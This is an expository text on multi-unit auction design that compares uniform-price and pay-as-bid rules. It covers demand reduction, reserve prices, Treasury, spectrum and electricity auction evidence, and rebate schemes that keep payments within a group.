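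The differences shrink as the number of bidders grows, and with enough bidders a risk-averse seller prefers the uniform-price rule to pay-as-bid because revenue varies less under it. Uniform pricing also leaves more of the gains to the bidders, which can attract more bidders. Ausubel and colleagues found that this advantage sometimes reverses the revenue ranking. Demand reduction by large bidders also leaves units for smaller ones, as A's did for C in Example 2.

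### Which bid should set the price?

A seller can set the uniform price at either the highest rejected bid or the last accepted bid. Most papers on uniform-price auctions with private information use the highest rejected bid, according to *Uniform price auction with quantity constraints* (2024), while electricity and treasury markets often use the last accepted bid. When agents want several units, neither rule guarantees that truthful reporting is an agent's best strategy, but the last accepted bid may protect revenue better.

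In the zero-revenue equilibrium, a high first bid discourages the rival from trying to win both units, because the rival would have to pay that amount for each. This high bid costs the bidder nothing, because her first bid never sets the price of a unit that she wins. If the last accepted bid set the price instead, the same bids would make the price equal to the lower of the two first bids, so discouraging the rival would no longer be free.

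Burkett and Woodward (2020), in *Uniform-Price Auctions with a Last Accepted Bid Pricing Rule*, proved that when the lowest winning bid sets the price, there is a unique equilibrium under a condition on total demand. Bidders submit the same bids as in a first-price auction for a single unit, where the winner pays the winning bid. When the highest rejected bid sets the price, some equilibria yield zero revenue, so the seller may be able to avoid them by changing which bid sets the price.

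### What a reserve price can do

A reserve price sets a minimum that bidders cannot avoid by reducing demand. Suppose two bidders have values between 0 and 100, and the seller sets a reserve of 33.33. A bidder whose value is above the reserve bids their value for the first unit and 33.33 for the second. If both values are above the reserve, each bidder buys one unit, and if only one is, that bidder buys both.

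Average revenue rises from zero to 59.26. Total value also rises, from 100 to 118.52, because a bidder with a low value no longer takes a unit from one with a higher value. In the earlier examples with unit demand, a reserve could only reduce efficiency. Břeský found that raising a low reserve in a uniform-price auction can increase both expected revenue and expected efficiency. Bidders respond by raising the bids that were furthest below their values, so more units go to those who value them most.

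The price in this example always equals the reserve. In *Reserve prices eliminate low revenue equilibria in uniform price auctions*, Burkett and Woodward (2020) proved that a reserve eliminates equilibria in which the price almost always equals the reserve if any bidder's opponents together want more than the whole supply. The example doesn't meet this condition because it has only two bidders, who each want two units, so each bidder's one opponent wants exactly the whole supply.

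Adding a third such bidder satisfies the condition. Without a reserve, the first two bidders could each bid 100 for one unit, whatever their values, and nobody would make any other bids. The price would be zero, and nobody could gain by bidding differently. With a reserve of 20, the first bidder stays out if her value is below 20. Both of the others may then want the unit she leaves, and each has a reason to bid slightly more than the other, which pushes bids above the reserve.

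### Experiments and spectrum auctions

Experiments confirm that bidders reduce demand when every unit sells at one price. Kagel and Levin (2001), cited by Ausubel and colleagues, found substantial demand reduction both with sealed bids and in auctions where the price changed as people bid. List and Lucking-Reiley (2000) also found it in internet experiments with two units and two bidders, the smallest case in which the theory predicts it. When they and Engelbrecht-Wiggans later auctioned sports cards to more than two bidders, demand reduction weakened as competition increased but did not disappear.

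These studies establish the behavior but do not settle how much revenue a seller loses because of it compared with another rule. Ausubel and colleagues report that laboratory comparisons have found slightly higher revenue under the uniform price than under pay-as-bid, except when bidders' marginal values fall steeply. That exception fits the theory, since a bidder gives up little by not buying a second unit worth much less than the first.

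How the auction reaches its price also matters. In *Seller Beware*, Winn, Parente and Porter (2016) report experiments in which both buyers and sellers responded to a price on a clock. Buyers reduced demand more when the price rose than when it fell, while sellers behaved much the same either way. A rising price lets buyers see that they could end the auction immediately by asking for fewer units.

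Spectrum auctions often work in this way, with bidders competing for several licenses as prices rise. Because the licenses are not always identical, the comparison with the theory is rough, but prices for similar licenses tend to converge. Ausubel and colleagues describe several cases:

- In a 1994 auction in the United States, the paging company PageNet stopped bidding on a third large license although the price was still below what it was worth to the company. It expected that continuing would drive up the price of the other two.
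- In a German auction in October 1999, ten blocks of spectrum were for sale and the two main bidders won five each. The auction took two rounds. In the first, one bidder in effect proposed the split, and in the second the other accepted it.
- In August 2000, Deutsche Telekom continued bidding for three blocks of German spectrum for about 40 rounds after it could probably have ended the auction by settling for two. It finally bought two blocks, for about $2 billion more.
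- Three months later, Austria held an auction with nearly the same rules and bidders. All but one of the bidders reduced demand at the first opportunity. The auction ended after 14 rounds, with prices only 15% above starting prices that were themselves one-seventh of the final German prices per person.

The bidders in the German and Austrian auctions of 2000 differed in number as well as experience. Austria had few enough bidders for everyone to win something by asking for less. The German auction still shows that a bidder can lose a great deal by not reducing demand, because Deutsche Telekom paid the extra $2 billion and got no more spectrum for it.

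### Many small bidders

The main defense of uniform pricing is that someone who buys a tiny share of the supply can hardly affect the price. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turned this idea into a formal condition. Suppose an agent of type t considers reporting t′ instead, and the other n − 1 agents' reports are independent draws from a distribution m that gives every possible report some chance. Let Uₙ(r, m) be the agent's average utility from reporting r. A rule is strategy-proof in the large if, for every such m and every ε > 0, once n is large enough,

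Uₙ(t, m) ≥ Uₙ(t′, m) − ε

for all t and t′. In a large enough market, therefore, no lie gains more than a negligible amount on average.

The condition is weaker than strategy-proofness because it allows small gains from misreporting, and because the agent does not know the others' exact reports. It is stronger than requiring truthfulness to be approximately a Bayesian equilibrium, because truthfulness must be nearly best for every distribution m, not just the one the agents all believe.

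The uniform-price rule satisfies the condition. Azevedo and Budish let supply grow in proportion to the number of bidders and hold each bidder's maximum quantity fixed. As the market grows, the price usually settles at one level that no single bidder can change. In the exceptional case where expected demand exactly equals supply, the price varies between two levels, but the chance that one bidder's report changes which level occurs approaches zero. Pay-as-bid fails the condition because even a bidder who cannot affect the clearing price can pay less by lowering a bid that is well above it.

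An earlier version of the paper, Azevedo and Budish (2016), shows how quickly the incentive to misreport disappears as the number of bidders, n, grows. It splits the gain from imitating another bidder into two parts. The first is the gain from receiving that bidder's units and payment with all prices unchanged. Under a uniform price this is never positive, because truthful bidders already get the purchase they like best at that price. The second comes from changing the price. Its average size falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, much as a single coin toss becomes less likely to decide whether most of n tosses are heads. Quadrupling the number of bidders therefore roughly halves the limit on the possible gain. Azevedo and Budish cite studies of government bond auctions that found negligible underbidding with as few as 13 bidders.

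The averaging is essential. Suppose there are two units per bidder, and one bidder knows that all the others will bid $100 per unit for two units. In Azevedo and Budish's version of the rule, the price is the highest at which demand meets or exceeds supply. If this bidder also asks for two units, demand equals supply and the price is $100. If she asks for one, the price falls to zero, however large the market is.

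The same thing happens if the others bid either $100 or $200 for two units, because they all still want two units at $100. This is why m must give every possible report some chance. This requirement can be stricter than necessary. For example, if the others each want four units and are equally likely to bid $25 or $100, a single bidder has almost no influence in a large market, even though only two reports have any chance of occurring.

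In 2001, Jeroen Swinkels analyzed large auctions with independent private values. According to Ausubel and colleagues, he found that uniform pricing and pay-as-bid become equal in expected revenue as the auction grows. Azevedo and Budish note that he also constructed a case with a limited range of values in which bidders can still affect the price in very large markets.

### One bidder who stays large

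These results require every bidder to become small compared with the market. Adding small bidders does not help if one bidder grows along with it. Suppose 1,000 small bidders want one unit each, with values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a large bidder values every unit at 80. There are 500 units. If the large bidder takes q of them, the small bidders get the other 500 − q, and the price has to be about

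50 + q/10.

If the large bidder is truthful, it takes 300 units at a price of 80 and gains nothing. If it asks for only 150, the price falls to 65 and it gains 15 on each unit, or 2,250 in total. The other 150 units go to small bidders who value them at between 65 and 80, so total value falls by about 1,125. With ten times as many small bidders and units, the large bidder would ask for 1,500 units and the price would still be 65.

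The small bidders benefit because they pay 65 instead of 80 and more of them get a unit. *Large Multi-Unit Auctions with a Large Bidder* (Baisa and Burkett, 2017) compares uniform pricing with pay-as-bid in markets of this kind. The large bidder prefers pay-as-bid, while under general conditions the small bidders prefer the uniform price. Neither rule is always better for revenue or efficiency.

Large bidders are common even in auctions with many participants. Ausubel and colleagues report that the five largest bidders in US Treasury auctions typically bought nearly half of an issue. A seller assessing the risk of demand reduction should therefore look at the share that the largest bidders want, as well as the number of bidders.

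### How bad can an equilibrium be?

In Example 2, demand reduction could reduce revenue to zero but total value only from 26 to 25. Computer scientists measure the worst-case loss of value with a ratio called the price of anarchy, which is the highest possible total value divided by the total value in the worst equilibrium.

A simple example gives a ratio well above one. Suppose there are three units. A values each of them at 1, while B values a first unit at 3 and has no use for more. The best allocation gives B one unit and A two, for a total value of 5. If B bids 1 for each of the three units and A bids nothing, B wins them all at a price of zero. A cannot gain by competing, because any unit A won would cost at least 1. The total value is then 3 instead of 5, so the ratio is 5/3. With k units and a value of k for B's first unit, the ratio is 2 − 1/k.

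B's bids in this example add up to no more than the units are worth to B. Without such a limit, the ratio could be arbitrarily large. In a second-price auction for one unit, a bidder with value 1 could bid 100 while a rival with value 99 bids zero. This is an equilibrium because the rival would have to pay 100 to win, but it loses almost all the possible value.

The usual no-overbidding condition therefore requires that a bidder's winning bids not exceed the value of the units won, at least on average. Under this condition, and with marginal values that never rise, earlier work had shown that the worst ratio lies between 2 − 1/k and about 3.146. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, found the exact value in September 2026 for auctions in which each bidder names one price and one quantity. It is

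(2 + w)/(1 + w) ≈ 2.188,

where w ≈ −0.159 is the solution of weʷ = −e⁻² between −1 and 0. An equilibrium therefore always keeps at least 45.7% of the maximum total value, whereas the earlier bound guaranteed only 31.8%. The lower figure still applies to the same broad class of equilibria if bidders may name a different price for each unit.

Such a guarantee follows from what a bidder could gain by changing her bid. Suppose she would get x units in the best allocation. She could bid their average value for each of x units. Kroll and colleagues show that this gains her at least the value of the x units minus x times a certain rival bid, roughly the one she has to beat to win them. If her equilibrium gain is small, that rival bid must be high. The no-overbidding condition then implies that the winning rivals also value their units highly, so total value cannot be very low. Choosing the number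 of units she bids for at random, with carefully calculated probabilities, improves the guarantee to 2.188.

The result covers coarse correlated equilibria, a broad class in which bids may be correlated and no bidder can gain by committing in advance to a different way of bidding. Repeated play approaches this class if every bidder uses a learning algorithm that does at least as well in the long run as any fixed bid. The same ratio holds when bidders have budgets, if the measure of total value caps each bidder's value at their budget.

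## Should winners pay the clearing price or their own bids?

Pay-as-bid also gives bidders a reason to misreport. If everyone in Example 2 bids truthfully under this rule, A pays 17 for two units worth 17 and gains nothing. By bidding 6.01 for each unit, A would win the same two and gain 4.98. A would gain even more, 5.99, by bidding 4.01 for a single unit. C would then get the third unit and total value would fall to 25, as it does when A reduces demand under a uniform price.

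Bidders who want several units therefore have reasons to misreport under both rules. To choose between the rules, a seller has to predict how bidders will behave in equilibrium or look at how they have behaved in practice. Much of the evidence comes from governments selling debt.

### Friedman's proposal

The US Treasury has auctioned short-term bills since 1929, and for decades winners paid their own bids. In 1959 the economist Milton Friedman proposed charging them all the clearing price instead. *Uniform-Price Auctions*, a 1995 Treasury study by Malvey, Archibald and Flynn, summarizes his case. The Treasury would no longer collect more from the highest bidders, but Friedman expected demand to rise by more than enough to make up for the lost revenue.

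One reason was the winner's curse. A Treasury note resells for the same price whoever owns it, but nobody knows that price beforehand, and the highest bidders tend to be those who have overestimated it. Under pay-as-bid they would pay for their own overestimates, so everyone bids cautiously. A clearing price depends less on any one bidder's mistake. Friedman also thought a clearing price would simplify bidding. Large dealers, who spend heavily on predicting the price, would lose their advantage, and more investors would bid directly.

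Friedman repeated the proposal in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 1991, during a scandal over the dealer Salomon Brothers' conduct in Treasury auctions. He wrote, "You need only know the maximum amount you are willing to pay." Five months later, the U.S. Treasury, SEC and Federal Reserve's *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (1992) made a similar argument, predicting that bids under a uniform price would reflect what investors really wanted.

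Ausubel and colleagues call this the "uniform-price auction fallacy" because it leaves out demand reduction by large dealers. The winner's curse is a sound reason to expect higher bids under a uniform price, but demand reduction is a reason to expect lower ones.

Malvey and colleagues acknowledged that the results ranking uniform pricing above pay-as-bid assumed each bidder wanted only one unit. They cited a 1993 model by Kerry Back and Jaime Zender in which bidders want several units and the ranking can reverse.

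### The Treasury's experiment

In September 1992 the Treasury began selling all its two-year and five-year notes at a uniform price. To judge the result, it compared the yields in each auction with those in the when-issued market, where dealers trade a note before the Treasury issues it. A higher yield means a lower price, so the difference between the two yields measures the discount that bidders obtained. Malvey and Archibald (1998), in *Uniform-Price Auctions*, an update of the earlier study, reported these averages in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point:

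| Notes | Pay-as-bid, June 1991 to August 1992 | Uniform price, September 1992 to May 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Five-year | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The improvement would be worth roughly $400,000 on a $10 billion sale of two-year notes, but neither difference was statistically significant. Malvey and Archibald still concluded that uniform pricing probably raised more, because only the pay-as-bid discounts differed significantly from zero. This is weak evidence because results varied more across uniform-price auctions, which would have made a discount of the same size harder to distinguish from zero.

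The change in who bought the notes was clearer. The share bought by the five largest competitive bidders fell from about 45% to 35% for two-year notes and from 53% to 36% for five-year notes. The Treasury had hoped to spread its debt more widely and counted this as a success. However, demand reduction by the largest dealers would have had the same effect, so the drop is not evidence that anyone bid more honestly.

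Other comparisons of actual auctions also give conflicting results. The Treasury had tried uniform pricing in six bond auctions in 1973 and 1974, and David Simon estimated that the discount was 7 to 8 basis points larger in those than under pay-as-bid. Malvey and colleagues note that a ban on trading bonds before the auction may have made dealers unusually cautious. When Mexico adopted uniform pricing in 1990, Steven Umlauf found that bidders' profits fell, although six large bidders were openly colluding at the time. For the later American auctions, Goldreich's *Underpricing in Discriminatory and Uniform-Price Treasury Auctions* found that uniform pricing halved the discount, while Nyborg and Sundaresan's *Discriminatory versus Uniform Treasury Auctions* (1996) reported mixed results.

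The United States kept uniform pricing. Most governments have not followed: in a 2021 OECD survey, 25 of 37 countries sold their securities pay-as-bid.

### The case for pay-as-bid

Pycia and Woodward (2026), in *A Case for Pay-as-Bid Auctions*, made the strongest theoretical argument so far for pay-as-bid, the majority's choice. They assume that all bidders have the same information and the same marginal values, which fall as the quantity rises. The seller doesn't need to know these values. They consider the assumption about bidders a fair approximation for much government debt, because similar securities already trade at public prices.

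Bidders may still be unsure how much is for sale. In the United States and Japan, for example, small investors can order securities without naming a price, and the competitive bidders get what remains. Suppose three bidders compete for a divisible good, each has a marginal value of 10 − q at quantity q, and total supply is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. The bidders are alike, so each will get at most 4.

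In equilibrium, each bidder's bid at a quantity of 4 must equal the marginal value of 6. If the bids were lower, one bidder could offer slightly more and take a much larger share whenever supply was near its maximum, at almost no extra cost. Bidders bid less than the marginal value for earlier units, because raising one of those bids wins more when supply is short but also means paying the higher bid whenever supply is plentiful.

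Pycia and Woodward proved that these considerations lead to only one equilibrium in which bidders do not randomize. Let v(q) be the marginal value at quantity q, n the number of bidders and F(x) the probability that supply is below x. The bid for quantity q is then an average of v(x/n) over all supplies x of at least nq, where the total weight on supplies above x is

[(1 − F(x)) / (1 − F(nq))]^((n − 1)/n).

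With very many bidders, the exponent is close to 1 and the weights are the probabilities of each supply, given that the bidder gets at least q. With fewer bidders, large supplies get more weight, and because marginal values are lower at those supplies, bids are lower. In the example, each bidder bids 7.6 − 0.4q, which falls from 7.6 for a first unit worth 10 to 6 at a quantity of 4.

If a seller learns the supply before the auction and announces it, all three bidders know their shares in advance and bid the marginal value of the last unit for every unit.

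| Supply | Revenue if announced | Revenue if kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.0 | 22.2 |
| 12 | 72.0 | 81.6 |
| Average over all supplies | 44.0 | 42.4 |

Keeping the supply secret earns the seller more when supply turns out to be large, because bidders have offered high prices for their first units in case supply was short. But it earns less when supply is small, and on average this loss outweighs the gain. Pycia and Woodward proved that under pay-as-bid, full disclosure always maximizes revenue. A seller who can choose the supply should fix it in advance and set a reserve price, as a monopolist facing uncertain demand would. In the example, the seller earns 72 by always selling 12 units.

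Under a uniform price, the seller could also earn 72 from a fixed supply of 12, but no more, because at any price above 6 some bidder would pay more for her last unit than it was worth. In the linear equilibrium described in the last section, however, each bidder would bid 10 − 2q, the price would be 2, and revenue would be only 24. A little uncertainty about supply can help the seller by eliminating some of the low-price equilibria.

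A reserve price of 6 would also solve the problem if the seller knew the bidders' values. If she does not, she has to set one reserve for all the values they might have. Pycia and Woodward proved that the best pay-as-bid auction then earns at least as much as the best uniform-price auction. They also gave a numerical example, assuming that bidders in the uniform-price auction play the equilibrium that survives small changes in supply. The best uniform-price auction earned 97.3% as much as the best pay-as-bid auction with ten bidders and 98.4% as much with 40. The government auctions for which they found figures had between 12 and 35 bidders.

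### Why the data show so little difference

Pycia and Woodward list twelve empirical studies that compare revenue under pay-as-bid and uniform pricing. Two found no statistically significant difference, six found slightly higher revenue under pay-as-bid, and four found slightly higher revenue under uniform pricing.

One explanation is that bidders know almost everything that matters. If supply is nearly certain and bidders share the same information, bids in a pay-as-bid auction are almost flat and close to the value of the last unit. A well-functioning uniform-price auction sells at about the same price. Governments' choices may also hide the difference. A government that cares about revenue would keep uniform pricing only where it did as well as pay-as-bid, so the uniform-price auctions that economists can study may be those where the rule works best.

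The theory is less reliable when bidders know different things. In the model, every bidder can calculate what the others will bid and how low the price could go. A bidder with poorer information cannot, and may pay far more than the market price under pay-as-bid, which was Friedman's concern. Pycia and Woodward say their main results still hold when bidders' information differs slightly. But they cite research by Olivier Armantier and Erwann Sbaï that found substantial differences among bidders for French debt, and a 2022 study of Mexico in which some bidders were well informed and others were not.

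Some evidence from both countries favors uniform pricing. Armantier and Sbaï estimated that it would have raised slightly more in France, and Umlauf found that bidders' profits fell under it in Mexico. But evidence from two countries is not enough to show which rule is better, especially when bidders in one of them were colluding. Ausubel and colleagues also showed that, in theory, either rule can raise more when bidders differ.

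### Inferring values from bids

Few governments use both rules in similar conditions, so economists often have to estimate what the other rule would have earned. Ali Hortaçsu and David McAdams did this in 2010 for Turkish government debt, which the Treasury sold pay-as-bid. In such studies, economists first use rivals' bids to estimate how likely a given bid was to win, then work out which values would have made the observed bid a sensible choice.

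Suppose a bidder offered 99 for a certain bond, and the data imply the following chances of winning it:

| Bid | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 98.99 | 55% |
| 99.00 | 60% |
| 99.01 | 65% |

Bidding 99.01 would have cost the bidder an extra 0.01 in the 60% of cases where 99 would have won, or 0.006 on average. It would also have won the bond in another 5% of cases. Since she did not bid 99.01, the bond must have been worth at most 99.13 to her. The same calculation for a bid of 98.99 shows that it was worth at least 99.11. She therefore shaded her bid by 0.11 to 0.13.

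These bounds depend on the assumption that the bidder was maximizing her profit and judged her chances correctly. Economists also have to combine data from several auctions to estimate those chances, which makes sense only if bidders played comparable equilibria in all of them. The uniqueness result supports that assumption for pay-as-bid auctions, at least when information is symmetric. Uniform-price auctions may have many equilibria, and high bids in them contain little information about values because a bidder rarely has to pay them. Malvey and Archibald observed that some bidders in the American auctions bid well above the market just to be sure of getting notes.

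Predicting behavior under the other rule is harder still. Hortaçsu and McAdams had to predict how Turkish bidders would have bid under a uniform price, although the theory allows many answers. According to Pycia and Woodward, they assumed that bidders would be truthful about the unit that sets the price. This assumption rules out demand reduction where it would matter most, so their estimate of uniform-price revenue is an upper limit. Hortaçsu and McAdams found no statistically significant difference between the rules, which is therefore good evidence that Turkey had little to gain by switching but does not rule out a loss.

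Hortaçsu and colleagues (2018) inferred bidders' values from their bids in uniform-price US Treasury auctions and found that bidders kept little of the surplus. If so, no other rule could have raised much more. They also found that bids for short-term securities were almost flat and that supply varied little. Pycia and Woodward point out that under these conditions pay-as-bid could not have raised much less. China has sold debt under both rules, which allows a more direct comparison. Barbosa and colleagues (2020) made that comparison and found no statistically significant difference in revenue.

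### Electricity

In electricity auctions, each producer states the lowest price it will accept, and the market operator buys the cheapest offers until it has met demand. Under pay-as-clear, the electricity industry's name for uniform pricing, every chosen producer receives the price of the highest accepted offer. Most markets for the next day's electricity work this way, according to *How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games?* (Vanelli, Como and Fagnani, 2025). Pay-as-bid is common in balancing markets, which correct last-minute gaps between supply and demand. British electricity auctions switched from uniform pricing to pay-as-bid in 2000, according to Ausubel (2014), and California debated a similar change around the same time.

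The debate resumed in Europe when gas prices soared in 2021 and 2022. Under uniform pricing, if the last plant needed to meet demand burns gas and requires €300 per megawatt-hour, a wind farm with almost no running costs also receives €300. Pay-as-bid seems to let consumers pay less for wind power. In 2021, the EU's agency for energy regulators considered alternatives to uniform pricing.

The European Commission defends pay-as-clear, still the usual rule in EU electricity markets. It argues that under pay-as-bid, low-cost producers "would simply bid at the price they expect the market to clear". The wind farm would ask for almost €300, and consumers would save nothing. If the wind farm guessed too high, it would stand idle while a gas plant ran instead. Under pay-as-clear, the Commission says, bids reveal the true costs of energy.

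Under pay-as-clear, producers have good reason to bid their costs only if they are small compared with the market. Suppose that two producers with no running costs can each supply three quarters of demand, and that bids may not exceed 6. In one equilibrium, the first producer bids 0 and the second bids 6, so consumers pay 6 for every unit. The second producer meets only a quarter of demand, but at a price of 6. The first has no reason to change its bid because it sells all it can at the same price.

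Under pay-as-bid, the first producer would have to raise its own bid to get a higher price, and the second could then undercut it. In equilibrium, both choose their bids at random between 2 and 6. Each earns 1.5 on average, the same as it could earn by bidding 6 and selling a quarter of demand. Consumers pay only 3 per unit on average.

*Rethinking Pricing in Energy Markets* (Caragiannis, Jiang and Skoulakis, 2025) extends this comparison to any number of producers with constant costs and limited capacities. The highest average price in any pay-as-bid equilibrium is never above the highest in any pay-as-clear equilibrium, and is strictly lower in a large family of markets. This result compares only the equilibria with the highest average prices. Pay-as-clear can also have equilibria with lower prices than pay-as-bid, and Caragiannis and colleagues proved that neither rule is better in every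 equilibrium of every market.

Vanelli and colleagues reached an even more favorable conclusion about pay-as-bid with a different model, in which costs rise with output and each producer offers a schedule of quantities at different prices. A producer who is paid its own bids wants to offer nothing below the clearing price and as much as possible close to it. Because rivals do the same, a producer who tries to raise the price loses a large quantity to them, which makes competition fierce. The model limits how steeply the quantity offered can rise with the price, since otherwise there may be no equilibrium unless producers randomize their offers. As this limit is relaxed, the equilibrium approaches perfect competition, with efficient production and a lower clearing price than in comparable uniform-price models.

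But the producers in this model face no uncertainty about demand, so they know what the clearing price will be, and the Commission's worry about wind farms guessing wrong does not arise. Both models also take the existing power plants as given. In a 2022 study, Bert Willems and Yueting Yu let the mix of plants change and found that pay-as-bid generally lowers prices but leads to an inefficient mix. Consumers could therefore gain from pay-as-bid in the short run but pay for badly chosen plants later.

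### Bidders who learn by algorithm

Electricity producers and bond dealers bid in similar auctions repeatedly, so they can learn from experience instead of calculating an equilibrium. Potfer and Perchet (2025), in *Comparing Uniform Price and Discriminatory Multi-Unit Auctions through Regret Minimization*, asked which price rule makes learning easier. They studied one buyer who knows her own values and faces rival bids drawn from the same unknown distribution in each of T auctions. Her regret is how much less she can expect to earn while learning than if she had always used the best fixed bids.

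If she sees all the rival bids after each auction, her regret grows roughly in proportion to √T under both rules. If she sees only what she won and paid, pay-as-bid becomes harder. The price she pays is her own bid, so it contains no new information about her rivals. Under a uniform price set by the highest rejected bid, the price may be a rival's bid. The table shows how fast regret must grow in the hardest cases, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors:

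| Units the buyer wants | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|
| One | T^(2/3) | 0 |
| Two | T^(2/3) | √T |
| Any number | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |

Over T = 1,000,000 auctions, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. A buyer who wants one unit has nothing to learn under a uniform price because she can bid her value from the start. This advantage can disappear for buyers who want many units, because they see a rival's bid only if it falls between particular bids of their own. It returns in some easier cases, such as when each rival wants one unit and all rivals bid in the same way.

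A price rule that makes it easier for bidders to learn how to bid does not necessarily give the other side of the market a better price. Caragiannis and colleagues simulated electricity markets in which all the producers used learning algorithms, and found that average prices were consistently lower under pay-as-bid.

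## What happens when the money must stay among the participants?

In an ordinary auction, the seller receives whatever the bidder pays, so the payment doesn't change their combined gain. But some groups have no seller. Partners who are splitting up might have to decide who keeps the company, and colleagues might share equipment that only a few of them can use at once. If the winners' payments leave such a group, the group is worse off by that amount.

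Suppose the agents in Example 1 own the two units jointly and allocate them by the Vickrey rule. The agents with values 10 and 8 win and pay 6 each. If an outsider receives the total payment of 12, the agents keep only 6 of the total value of 18, less than the 11.2 they would get from a lottery.

They could divide the 12 equally, 2.4 each, but then the agent with value 6 would have a reason to lie. If he reported 7.99, he would still not get a unit, but he would raise the total payment to 15.98 and his own share to about 3.20.

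### Why the budget does not balance

A rule balances its budget if the participants' payments sum to zero, so no money enters or leaves the group. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1979 that an efficient, strategy-proof rule cannot in general balance its budget.

Two agents and one unit are enough to show the conflict. Every efficient, strategy-proof rule uses Groves payments, so each agent pays an amount that depends only on the other's report, minus the value that the other agent receives. Because the unit goes to the agent with the higher report, the payments sum to zero only if

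h₁(r₂) + h₂(r₁) = max(r₁, r₂).

Suppose each agent might report 0 or 10. Adding the equation for two reports of 0 to the equation for two reports of 10 gives

h₁(0) + h₂(0) + h₁(10) + h₂(10) = 0 + 10 = 10.

Adding the equations for the two cases in which the reports differ gives the same four terms on the left, but 10 + 10 = 20 on the right. No choice of h₁ and h₂ can satisfy both. The argument does not use individual rationality, so forcing the agents to take part would not help.

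### Rebates

The group can still recover much of the money. Martin Bailey (1997) and Ruggiero Cavallo (2006) proposed giving each agent a rebate of 1/n of the revenue that the other agents would have generated alone. An agent's report does not affect the agent's own rebate, so truthful reporting stays safe. In Example 1 the rebates are:

| Agent's value | Revenue from the other four | Rebate | Agent's final gain |
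|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The rebates return 8.4 of the 12, and the agents keep 14.4. When the units are identical and marginal values do not rise, as here, removing an agent never raises revenue, so the rebates can never exceed the money collected.

Rebates pay agents who get no unit, so the group must fix its membership beforehand or people will join just to collect the money. Rebates can also cause envy. Mackenzie and Trudeau (2026) point out in *Endogenous shareholding auctions* that with one unit, the second-highest bidder may envy the third-highest. In Example 1, the agent with value 6 receives half as much as each of the two agents with lower values.

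The Bailey–Cavallo rebates return less if the lowest values are very low. If the agents with values 3 and 1 had no use for a unit, only 4.8 of the 12 would come back. Two groups of researchers independently looked for the rebates with the best worst-case guarantee: Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, and Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With m units and n agents who each want one, the largest share of the revenue that the group can lose under the best rebates is

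L(m) = C(n − 1, m) / [C(n − 1, m) + C(n − 1, m + 1) + … + C(n − 1, n − 1)].

To calculate an agent's rebate, the planner ranks the other agents' reports and multiplies the k-th highest, for each k from m + 1 to n − 1, by

(−1)^(k − m − 1) × m L(m) / (k L(k)).

With two units and five agents, the worst-case optimal rebate to each agent is 5/11 of the third-highest report among the others, minus 3/11 of the fourth-highest. The group never loses more than 6/11 of the revenue, or about 55%, compared with 60% under Bailey–Cavallo. For the values in Example 1, however, the worst-case optimal rebates return 7.64, less than the 8.4 from Bailey–Cavallo.

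The advantage is much greater with one unit and many agents:

| Agents | Largest share lost, Bailey–Cavallo | Largest share lost, optimal rebates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 40% | 27% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.0036% |

For any fixed number of units, each additional agent eventually cuts the largest loss roughly in half. Moulin measured the lost money against the total value of the units rather than against the revenue, and got the same rebates and the same formula.

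His results also show that rebates work badly when units are plentiful. If there are units for clearly fewer than half of the agents, the worst-case loss shrinks exponentially as the number of agents, n, grows. If there are units for about half, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If there are units for two thirds, at least half of the total value can be lost however large n is. If there is one unit fewer than there are agents, no rebates improve on the Vickrey rule's worst case, in which the agents keep nothing.

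These limits apply when nobody may end up worse off than by staying out. Without that condition, the largest possible loss with ten agents and nine units falls from 100% to 0.35%, but the planner then has to charge some agents who gain nothing. In Moulin's rule for three agents and two units, if one agent values a unit at 10 and the other two have no use for one, each of those two must pay 2.

Guo and Conitzer extended their rebates to agents who want several units, and the same guarantee holds if marginal values never rise. In Example 2, the Bailey–Cavallo rebates are 1.33 for A, 1.67 for B and 2.33 for C. They return 5.33 of the 16 collected, which leaves the bidders with a total value of 15.33 after payments and rebates. If each bidder took one unit for free, the total would be 25. When bidders cannot recover most of their payments, finding the efficient allocation may not be worth what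 they pay.

### Giving up some efficiency to keep all the money

A group can keep all its money if it leaves one agent out of the auction and gives that agent the payments. That agent cannot influence the amount, and the others bid in an ordinary Vickrey auction, so no one gains by misreporting. Drexl and Kleiner (2015), in *Optimal private good allocation*, describe earlier proposals of this kind by Faltings and Moulin.

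Suppose the group in Example 1 draws this agent at random. If it draws the agent with value 10, the units go to the agents with values 8 and 6, for a total of 14. If it draws the agent with value 8, the total is 16, and otherwise it is 18. The average is 16.8, more than the group keeps with either kind of rebate:

| Rule | Value of the allocation | Money lost | Agents keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey without rebates | 18 | 12 | 6 |
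| Lottery | 11.2 | 0 | 11.2 |
| Vickrey with worst-case optimal rebates | 18 | 4.36 | 13.64 |
| Vickrey with Bailey–Cavallo rebates | 18 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| One random agent receives the payments | 16.8 | 0 | 16.8 |

On average, this rule loses 1/n of what the winners would have kept under the Vickrey rule without rebates. In this example, the loss is a fifth of 6, or 1.2.

*Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) proves that if agents might attach any values to the outcomes, a strategy-proof rule must ignore at least one agent's values whenever it balances the budget exactly, does not randomize and treats all outcomes alike.

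Keeping the money among the participants is less restrictive when allocating private goods. In *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms*, Mishra and Sharma (2016) constructed a rule for a single unit that is strategy-proof, treats agents alike, has payments that sum to zero and never leaves anyone worse off. With at least 14 agents, it gives the unit to the agent with the highest value more than 99% of the time. A rule that excluded one of 14 agents at random and gave the unit to the highest-value agent among the rest would do so only 93% of the time.

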